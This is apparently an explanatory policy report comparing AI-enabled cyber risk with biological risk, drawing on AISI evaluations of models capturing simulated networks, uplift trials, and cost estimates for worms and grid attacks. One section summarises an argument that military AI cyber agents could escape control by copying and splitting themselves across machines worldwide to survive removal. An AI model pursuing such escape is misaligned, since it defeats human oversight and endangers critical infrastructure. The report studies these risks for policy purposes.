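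Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. With a doubling every 4.7 months, it would take nearly two years for the time horizon to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours. Anthropic unveiled Mythos Preview the spring after Sonnet 4.5 came out, and it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish a precise trend, and AISI was unsure whether the two models marked a new pace of progress or a one-off jump. The earlier acceleration looks more reliable, because leaving out any single model kept the February estimate of the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

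The February estimate was internal until AISI published it in May. Part of the British government therefore knew before Mythos that progress had sped up sharply, but outsiders did not yet have the figure.

Individual tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to chain many together. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to capture the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

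In May AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It captured the network in six of ten attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", a second simulation focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, in three of ten. The earlier checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing sections, so its failure was poor evidence of how it would do against industrial systems.

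In a two-year forecast, the NCSC expected AI to help least with moving through a network after the first break-in. The forecast period had just ended when Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones. The testers gave the model access at the start, so it did not have to break in from outside. The networks were small and had no security staff or defensive software to block an intruder. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

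This last omission affects how worrying three successes in ten attempts are. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 30% chance each time would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. On a monitored network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The simulation also stopped when the model had captured the network, so it did not measure how much harm an attacker could then do.

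### Was Mythos a sudden jump?

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's claims for Mythos Preview. One of the best known, Bruce Schneier, called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their doubts also matter for the period before April 2026, because if older models could do nearly the same things, officials had missed strong evidence that they could have obtained for some time.

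In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It reached different conclusions about the ability to find vulnerabilities and the ability to build exploits for them.

To measure skill at exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. A later model, Mythos 5, scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found an improvement in its own tests on real software, where Mythos Preview often produced exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked and earlier models rarely did.

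Epoch also explained why some people had seen little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had relied on benchmarks that were too easy to distinguish the two models. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger. AISI's results fit this account, since GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested each captured the simulated network three times in ten.

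It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model to secure important software, and a sudden increase in searching would turn up more flaws even if the model were no better than earlier ones. The startup AISLE also claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw that has already been located may be easier than finding it unaided.

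Curl, one of the most heavily audited code libraries in the world, gives some idea of what earlier tools could do. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that AI was already very good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos. That is plausible, but curl may simply have had few flaws left to find after so much checking.

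Epoch judged overall that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at building exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This could still matter a great deal in practice, because people would spend less time checking its reports. But early users found they had to direct the models and validate their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

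The weak-evidence explanation only partly fits this history. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, describes models as already sophisticated at hacking throughout 2025, and Opus 4.6 as a notable jump in February 2026. Models therefore probably had some of the abilities most useful to attackers before Mythos. In April, Anthropic and AISI showed a model building its own exploits and capturing an entire network without help, which was much harder to dismiss than the earlier evidence.

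Earlier evidence had done little to change the rules. Anthropic dropped hacking from its main safety policy about three months after it reported the Chinese campaign. New York's legislators still kept their narrow clause on AI hacking in March 2026, but they were largely aligning their law with California's, so the decision may not reflect their view of the evidence. Expert opinion changed more clearly after April. In July 2025, the specialists in Washington had agreed to describe AI's effect as "incremental". Galvin (2026) reported in *AI will elevate near-term cybersecurity risks* that a June 2026 expert consultation by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, described frontier AI as "rapidly expanding what is possible" for both attackers and defenders.

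### Was the evidence on biology any stronger?

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a more systematic test than the ones that had alarmed heads of government in 2023. It used AI models from that summer and published the final results in early 2024, after the Bletchley summit.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which twelve teams of three researchers played groups, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction, planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and, separately, on whether the operation would. The overall score was the square root of the product of the two, so that a plan could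 not do well on the strength of one alone.

AI made no statistically significant difference to the teams' scores. Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher on average than teams with only the internet, and teams with the second model scored 0.56 points lower. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and it did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

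Mouton and colleagues added a team whose members knew a great deal about language models, and it scored almost twice as high as comparable teams, as Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They took this as a sign that a team's make-up mattered more than its access to AI, but it might also mean that most of the other teams did not know how to use the models well.

The study's lack of a clear effect did not end the concern. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, a 2024 commentary by RAND and Johns Hopkins researchers, called AI "still unpredictable" and urged governments to work out faster which biological risks deserved most attention. This position was reasonable, since the study had not shown that future models would be safe, but it asked governments to prepare before anyone had demonstrated the danger.

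Evidence was still scarce in June 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable on biology, a month before the one on hacking. The Federation's summary, in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), calls evidence the "binding constraint" on reducing the risk. One participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

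A much larger trial followed that summer, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants received no instructions for the procedures and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

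Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), and its members tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. They did badly at assembling DNA partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

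Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore probably helped a little, but the data are compatible with no help.

This result does not rule out a biological danger from AI. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models or more skilled users might do considerably better.

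In both biology and hacking, a good test score can overstate what a model would achieve in practice. Frontier models outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks but gave novices little help in a laboratory. AISI's simulated networks left out the people and software that would try to stop an intruder. The gap is probably smaller for hacking, because a model can act on a simulated network much as it would on a real one, while a biology benchmark tests knowledge and leaves out the manual work.

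By February 2026, the public evidence was stronger for hacking than for biology. Anthropic had documented a state using AI for most of an espionage campaign, while two controlled studies of biology had found no clear effect. Weak early evidence explains fairly well why official attention to hacking grew when it did. Models struggled with beginners' exercises in early 2024 but captured a whole simulated network in April 2026, and official attention grew soon afterwards. Weak evidence does not explain why officials focused on biology first, because in 2023 the evidence was poor for both dangers. Over the next two years it improved faster for hacking, yet biology remained the greater official concern.

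Real cases of AI-assisted hacking may even have delayed official concern about it. Agencies and companies could see that state hackers in 2024 were mostly asking AI for help with research, translation and debugging, so they had grounds for calling AI's effect incremental. Nobody had a comparable record for biology, so officials had to reason from what a future attacker might do. They could have reasoned about hacking in the same way, but they mostly judged it by what attackers were already doing, most likely because they expected a mistake about biology to do far more harm.

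## Could an AI-enabled cyberattack be a catastrophe at all?

Past events give some support to the expectation that hacking would do less harm than biological threats. The costliest cyberattack so far did roughly $10 billion of damage, and researchers have linked only dozens of deaths to hacking, while COVID-19 killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. But concern about catastrophe is about the worst attack that could happen, and a few decades of records may not include anything like it.

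### What the worst attacks have cost

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, judge that the two most expensive cyberattacks in history were probably WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. The attackers did not have to develop the exploits, which were the most difficult part. The US National Security Agency had built them, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms were using them within two months.

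WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya also showed a ransom note, but it wiped the whole disk, and victims who paid got nothing back. The attackers aimed it at Ukraine, where a government official said it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It also spread to multinational firms. Maersk, which has about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, came to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*.

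The usual figure of $10 billion for NotPetya has less evidence behind it than its frequent repetition suggests. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, found only one academic study that explained how it reached its estimate. Its researchers counted $1.8 billion in reported losses at eight firms outside Ukraine that the worm hit directly. They then compared those firms' business customers with similar companies that had no such connection, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in revenue.

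The $9.1 billion total, or about $12 billion in 2026 money, could be too high, because rivals may have gained the lost sales. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about his country's losses, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

The figures for WannaCry are weaker still. If each infected machine cost as much as one infected by NotPetya, the total would be about $4 billion, which Halstead and Righetti treat as an upper limit. Scaling up from the losses of England's National Health Service gives about $1 billion. Estimates for some older worms are much larger, such as $65 billion for SoBig in 2003, but nobody has published the calculations behind them. At a single congressional hearing that year, estimates for SoBig ranged from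 $500 million to $30 billion.

Two events in 2024 came close to this scale. In February, criminals used ransomware against Change Healthcare, which processes claims and payments for much of the American health system. Its owner, UnitedHealth, put its own costs for the year at about $3 billion. That figure excludes what hospitals, doctors and pharmacies lost while waiting to be paid.

In July, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The outage was an accident, and the computers' data survived. It gives some idea of how far a failure at one supplier can spread within hours, but an attacker who controlled the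 same update channel could also have wiped the machines.

Most serious attacks cost far less than any of these. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million from the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from a law firm in 2026. A ransom is only part of what an attack costs its victim, but even several times these sums would be small compared with the losses from NotPetya.

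Several cyberattacks have therefore caused more than $1 billion in damage, the lowest of the usual financial thresholds for a catastrophe and the one California and New York chose. One may have reached $10 billion. No credible estimate for any attack exceeds about an eighth of $100 billion.

### How many people have died

Dollar estimates mostly leave out deaths, which are harder to trace to an attack than lost revenue is. Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay, health researchers at the University of Minnesota, made the best-known attempt to count them. They matched a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. They looked at patients already in hospital when an attack began. The attack had not affected these patients' admission, so a sudden rise in deaths among them was more likely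 to come from the disruption than from a change in who was being treated.

About 3 in 100 of these patients normally died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 during an attack. The researchers estimated from this that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and people whom ambulances had to take to more distant hospitals.

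One case shows why confirmed deaths are rare. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. A year later, the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Investigators can rarely be more definite than that, because patients who die after a delay were usually already ill.

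The true toll is probably well above the estimates. But even at a hundred times the Minnesota researchers' upper figure, it would be fewer than 7,000 deaths over six years, spread over many attacks, and nothing in this record resembles an engineered pandemic.

### Expected harm and tail risk

Something can be dangerous because it happens often or because it does enormous harm when it happens, so a record of small harms does not settle how dangerous it is. Analysts combine frequency and size in a figure called expected harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate it for each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average harm when one does, then add up the results for all types.

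| Invented danger | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against ordinary firms | 1,000 | 5% | $10 million | $500 million |
| An attack on systems that a whole economy shares | 1 | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $500 million |

The ransomware gangs succeed about fifty times a year. If the attempts are independent, the annual losses they cause will fall between roughly $360 million and $640 million in about 19 years out of 20. Firms can budget for that, and insurers can price it. The attack on shared systems causes no losses in 1,999 years out of 2,000 and $1 trillion in losses in the other. The expected harm is the same, but only the attack on shared systems carries a tail risk, a small chance of an outcome far worse than usual.

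If the trillion-dollar danger is real and has existed for fifty years, there is still a 97.5% chance that no such event would have happened yet. The lack of one so far is therefore very weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist.

An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so Anterola and colleagues estimate its chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the stages. If an attack has four stages and an intruder has a 50% chance at each, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. A model that makes one stage certain only doubles that chance. A model that raises all four stages to 80% makes the attack work 41% of the time, more than six times as often. Modest help at every stage can therefore add more risk than perfect help at one, which is partly why testers are interested in whether a model can complete a whole attack.

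### Half a trillion dollars in small pieces

Real cybercrime looks much more like the ransomware in the example. Estimates of its total cost range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. One of the most widely quoted, in Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026), is a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which the company says it reached by compounding upward from $3 trillion in 2015. At the low end, complaints to the FBI in 2024 reported $16.6 billion in losses, which is a minimum because it covers only what victims told one American agency.

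Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 estimates and built their own from three parts:

- **Individuals** lose about $200 billion a year. This comes from a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults, adjusted for inflation and for types of crime the survey did not ask about, and then scaled up to the world by the size of its economy.
- **Businesses** lose about $200 billion, counting both stolen money and the cost of responding. The basis is a British government survey, scaled up in a similar way.
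- **Defence** costs about another $100 billion. Firms and governments spend roughly twice that on security each year, but some of the money goes on cleaning up after attacks, and the researchers simply assumed that half did.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. It leaves out deaths, lost business, stolen trade secrets and damage to national security, which together could exceed the total itself.

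The figure for individuals is especially uncertain because it assumes that the six crimes in the survey make up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals. Lukosiute and colleagues also give a share of 14% for 2024, which would roughly double the losses. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, cites research suggesting that scammers alone took more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25, which would fit better with a higher figure. Still, outsiders can check the method behind the $500 billion estimate, which they can't do for most other estimates.

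If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, AI could cause damage on a scale that companies call catastrophic without doing anything spectacular. A 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year, and a 2% rise would add $10 billion. Criminals could cause such a rise by doing more of what they already do, slightly faster. But nobody could confirm it from the totals, because the uncertainty about the present level is several times larger than the rise.

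The state laws would not cover a surge of smaller attacks either, because they count only single incidents. The $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI came from about 860,000 complaints, an average of about $19,000 each. Lukosiute and colleagues think company safety policies overlook this kind of harm. They point out that the EU's Code of Practice refers to "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" without requiring one enormous event, so it might cover many smaller attacks.

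Calling this a catastrophe would stretch the word, though. Half a trillion dollars is about 0.5% of the world's annual output, and societies have absorbed it while continuing to put more of their business online. A further $100 billion spread over millions of victims would be a serious policy failure, but few officials would respond as they would to the loss of a city. Anterola and colleagues add that the total includes spending on defence, so it cannot be compared directly with the damage that counts under California's law.

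### Halstead's argument from the record

Before Mythos, Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* quoted John Halstead, who contributed to both the worm and the cybercrime estimates, as saying that "the base rate of damages from cyberattacks just doesn't seem all that big". He reasoned that if the worst attack ever cost $10 billion, hacking has not been world-changing, and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. A US government review supports this. Apart from the two worms, the costliest large attacks it found were the thefts of data from the federal personnel office ($760 million) and the health insurer Anthem ($376 million).

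He also thought that attacking the best-protected infrastructure set "a very high capability bar", because the work is varied and involves unfamiliar systems, so an AI able to do it would be close to matching people at most things. This argument has held up less well than his argument about damage, because it depended on what models could do at the time.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, objected in the same article that nobody has a database of harms from systems that have never existed before, so people may feel safer than they are. That is true of any new technology and does not by itself show that the danger is large. The objection is stronger when someone can explain why past harm was mild and what might change, as Halstead and Righetti did for worms in July 2026.

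### Why the 2017 worms could have been worse

Both attacks were limited by luck and by the attackers' choices. WannaCry checked whether a meaningless web address existed, and stopped encrypting files if it did. Seven hours into the attack, a researcher registered the address and accidentally stopped most of the damage. NotPetya used the leaked exploit to spread only within a network. If the attackers had also used it to spread between networks, as WannaCry did, the worm could have reached far more countries. In both cases, Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw, so many potential victims were safe before the attack began.

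The two worms infected hundreds of thousands of machines, whereas the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 had infected 50 million in ten days. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the damage in 2017 to versions that spread across the world, and estimate that the worst case would have cost on the order of $100 billion. They call their methods naive and warn that better security may have made such an attack less damaging today. But their scenario is a specific way to reach the highest of the usual financial thresholds for a catastrophe, and it requires only modest changes to attacks that happened.

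They argue that such worms have been rare since then because of a shortage of what they call elite exploits, which work on very widely used software, spread without any action by the user, and give the attacker extensive control of each machine. The other steps in building a worm are much easier. Between 1998 and 2005, when software was less secure, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Most recent major worms came from states. If AI made elite exploits easy to develop, many people whom better security had shut out might try again.

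This considerably weakens the argument from the base rate. Damage may have been low in recent years because few people could build such a weapon, and AI could change that.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with a strong record in forecasting. Respondents were asked to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, develop an elite exploit, and that anyone could download the model without safeguards. Their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 was roughly three times as high in this scenario as in one with no further progress in AI. Their estimate of the expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year.

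Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they had read a draft of the report before answering, so their opinions were not independent. Their timing estimates also proved poor. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. After Mythos, Halstead and Righetti called those dates conservative and thought it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would already reach that level.

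Even in this scenario, the expected damage from worms would be a fraction of what everyday cybercrime already costs, but more of the harm could come at once. Millions of computers run the same operating system, so they have the same flaws, and one exploit can work on all of them within hours. Attacks by fifty separate ransomware gangs on fifty firms would rarely all succeed in the same week, whereas firms that rely on the same vulnerable software can all fail in one afternoon and then have to compete for the same specialists to help them recover.

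### Blackouts and industrial equipment

Damage to physical equipment is the other obvious route to a much larger disaster. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (February 2026) described an AI-enabled attack that could close hospitals, black out cities and disrupt government systems. A month later, a senior US energy official warned that the growing electricity grid gave adversaries more to attack, though McDonnell (2026) noted in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach.

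A small failure in a power grid can become a large one. Chin describes how minor faults in complex, tightly connected systems can interact and bring down the whole system. In a scenario from the insurer Lloyd's, cited in an older Council on Foreign Relations report, attackers needed to disable only 10% of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout.

However, a blackout would have to be very large to be a catastrophe. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimated that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is some 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

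Van der Merwe considered two kinds of attack. In one, attackers would physically damage critical equipment. In the other, they would set off a cascading blackout and then keep operators from restoring power. The main obstacle to both was organisation, rather than a single difficult skill like developing the exploits that worms depend on. Attackers would have to combine many abilities and strike dozens or hundreds of targets. AI agents might eventually provide the labour for this, but van der Merwe thought a model that let unskilled attackers do it would probably pose more serious risks in other fields too. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such attacks, but fear of retaliation appears to restrain them outside wartime.

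He therefore concluded that the $100 billion scenario was a poor trigger for costly safeguards, and that attacks causing $10 billion in damage, which look much easier to carry out, might be a more useful one. Hacking was also a weak first route to official concern because someone can accept that a catastrophic attack on the grid is possible and still doubt that officials should plan their AI rules around it.

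Three of the most careful estimates here, on cybercrime, worms and the grid, come from GovAI, and Halstead and Righetti worked on two of them. They agree that the serious debate is over the range from $10 billion to $100 billion, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

### Weapons that spread by themselves

Dubber and Lazar (2025) make a bolder case in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They imagine that armed forces build software agents to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, and that these agents escape control. In their view, AI safety researchers had overlooked this danger because they were mostly thinking about systems far more intelligent than humans, and military AI ethicists had overlooked it because they were mostly thinking about armed robots. A robot that escapes control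 soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, which software doesn't need.

Dubber and Lazar first argue that an AI-enabled cyberattack is feasible. Security specialists divide an attack into seven stages, known as the cyber kill chain, and they list AI tools or experiments that could handle each of the first six. AI was still weakest at the last stage, in which the attacker decides what to do with the captured systems. Dubber and Lazar sketch an agent in which a central module makes the plan and directs other modules that search for information, find flaws, write malware and deceive people. If ordered to disrupt an election, the agent would break into the electoral commission, learn when officials print the voter rolls, and wipe the servers and their backups just before that date.

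They then explain that a state would build such agents to gain leverage by threatening another country's power, fuel and water, so the agents would probably specialise in critical infrastructure. A small state could also use one as a "dead hand" that strikes back automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership. Rival states would be racing each other and might deploy the agents before testing them properly.

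As a last step, an agent could escape by copying itself to machines around the world, or by dividing itself among many machines and storing each part in several places. If defenders removed some parts, the rest could rebuild them. Removing the agent completely might require re-engineering large parts of the world's telecommunications.

Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too fragile to survive alone. They reply that network traffic follows strict formats and is easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did great damage without being able to adapt at all. The second is that defenders would notice such large programs moving around. They reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from well-resourced companies without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent could place its full model on a few powerful machines and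 leave tiny programs elsewhere. Finally, they doubt that an international ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and a state that reveals one for inspection makes it useless.

They are more convincing about an agent's ability to survive than about the damage it could do. They show how an agent might be very hard to remove, but they don't estimate how many people it would kill or what it would cost, and their worked example is a spoiled election. Dividing a large model among distant machines makes it harder to destroy, but they admit it also slows the model down. A slow agent would have more trouble outpacing the people trying to repair a power station. They regard the loss of speed as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

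Researchers have since brought parts of the idea closer to practice by building a prototype worm in an isolated virtual environment, Scientific American reports. The worm uses AI to adapt to different weaknesses, while earlier worms could only follow their designers' instructions. This supports the claim about feasibility, but it does not show that such a worm could survive for long against real defenders or keep a city's water off.

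### How a pathogen differs

The agents that Dubber and Lazar describe share the features that make people fear infectious diseases. They reproduce and spread beyond their target, and their makers cannot call them back. These features are usually part of the case for treating biological threats differently from cyberattacks, so it is unclear how much of that contrast remains.

The most important difference is that a dangerous biological virus injures or kills the people it infects, while malware harms machines. People suffer from malware only if they depended on an infected machine and had no substitute, and somebody can intervene at each of these points. Hospitals can go back to paper, engineers can run a plant by hand, and a company with good backups can rebuild its network.

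Software makers can sometimes send a fix to millions of machines within days, while developing, testing and distributing a vaccine has usually taken much longer. WannaCry also had a kill switch that an outsider could use to stop it from spreading, and no biological virus has one.

In other respects, the contrast is weaker than it looks. Many biological weapons, such as anthrax, do not spread from person to person, and neither do toxins or chemical agents. An anthrax attack could be terrible, but like a bomb, it would harm only the people it reached. Laws and company policies often put all of these weapons in one category with contagious diseases, but only a small part of that category can cause a pandemic.

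Computers can be more alike than people are. A disease affects the old and the young differently, and some people usually have partial immunity, but every unpatched copy of a program has the same flaw. A worm can also cross the world in hours, well before anyone understands what it does.

Attackers also cannot reliably recall a worm. The attackers behind NotPetya aimed it at one country, but it harmed companies in many others. Some of the steps that stand between malware and harm to people also disappear as people depend more on computers. For example, a hospital that no longer keeps paper records cannot go back to them. If water, power, fuel and communications all failed for weeks, people would die of thirst, cold and untreated illness, even if the cyberattack was only an indirect cause.

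In that last scenario, a cyberattack could plausibly kill as many people as a pandemic, but only if many systems failed together and stayed broken while engineers tried to repair them. The published estimates do not describe in any detail how this could happen. Officials could point to natural pandemics as evidence that a pathogen can kill millions, but the precedent they have for hacking is NotPetya, whose effects most people outside the affected firms hardly noticed.

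### What experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew well, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for the period to late 2030.

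The category that included cyberattacks tied for the highest score, 3.49, with AI's dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. The experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance if they took practical, affordable ones. Of all the participants, 26.8% included it among the three risks that worried them most, a larger share than for any other risk.

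But the category was "weapons and cyberattacks", which combined hacking with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. An expert who feared only an engineered pathogen and one who feared only a collapse of the power grid could have given the same answer. The study therefore does not rank hacking against biological weapons, and the 21% is not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack.

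The high figures across the whole list are a further reason for caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks, including false information, at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs, which nobody has checked against real frequencies.

The definition of catastrophe may be part of the explanation. It set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. The first two figures imply a value of $100,000 per life, far less than governments use when they decide what to spend on safety. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. On their scale, NotPetya would fall at the top of the second-highest level, "severe", which ran from $100 million to $10 billion. A global worm of the kind Halstead and Righetti describe could reach the highest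 level without killing anyone. But to kill a million people, an attack would have to disable power, water and hospitals simultaneously for a long time, and nobody has yet modelled such a failure.

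## Had decades of hacking and warnings dulled the alarm?

Nobody has modelled in detail how a cyberattack could kill a million people, but American officials have been warning of digital catastrophe since the 1990s. When frontier models arrived, the predicted disaster had still not happened, and ordinary breaches had become routine for businesses. Both facts could have made it harder to alarm people about AI hacking, though in different ways.

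Decades of hacking and warnings could have dulled the alarm in two ways. One is *habituation*, in which constant breaches come to seem normal, so each new one causes less concern. A shopkeeper who has never heard the warnings may stop worrying about online fraud because it happens every week. If habituation was at work, worry should have fallen as attacks became more common. The other is *lost credibility*, in which repeated warnings of a disaster that never came make the next warning easy to dismiss. A security analyst may treat every breach as serious and still dismiss talk of national collapse. If the warnings had lost credibility, the people who remembered them best should have been the most sceptical about AI.

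### The "cyber Pearl Harbor"

The most persistent warning was of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton, 2019) traces the phrase through the American debate from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. An admirer endorsing a book by the security writer Schwartau credited him with an early version, "Electronic Pearl Harbor", and with testifying to Congress about it.

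Sceptics appeared early. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, George Smith pointed out that the nationwide blackouts, looted treasury, dead telephones and unresponsive emergency services described in the warnings were all still hypothetical. In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive that Prieto calls the first White House effort to raise the alarm about the country's dependence on cyberspace. Despite the sceptics, national security leaders and major newspapers kept repeating the warnings for two decades.

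Some experts had lost patience with such warnings by the later 2000s. James Lewis, a former Clinton administration official at the think tank CSIS, said he had first seen the phrase "digital Pearl Harbor" in 1995. In conference remarks carried by OODA Loop, he said there had been more than 1,800 international terrorist attacks since then, but no comparable headlines about cyberterrorism. He compared the inflated estimates of risk to the inflated share prices of the dot-com boom.

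The best-known warning came later, in 2012, when Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, said a cyber Pearl Harbor could bring down the country's electricity, transport, banking and government (quoted in Shandler, Gross and colleagues, *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, 2021). He was still repeating it in 2019 (Lawson and Middleton, *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, C4ISRNET, 2019).

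Lawson and Middleton found that the phrase kept much the same meaning for 25 years, referring to catastrophic physical destruction through attacks on critical infrastructure. Government officials did the most to spread it, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically. The officials were often vague about who would carry out such an attack and often lacked supporting evidence.

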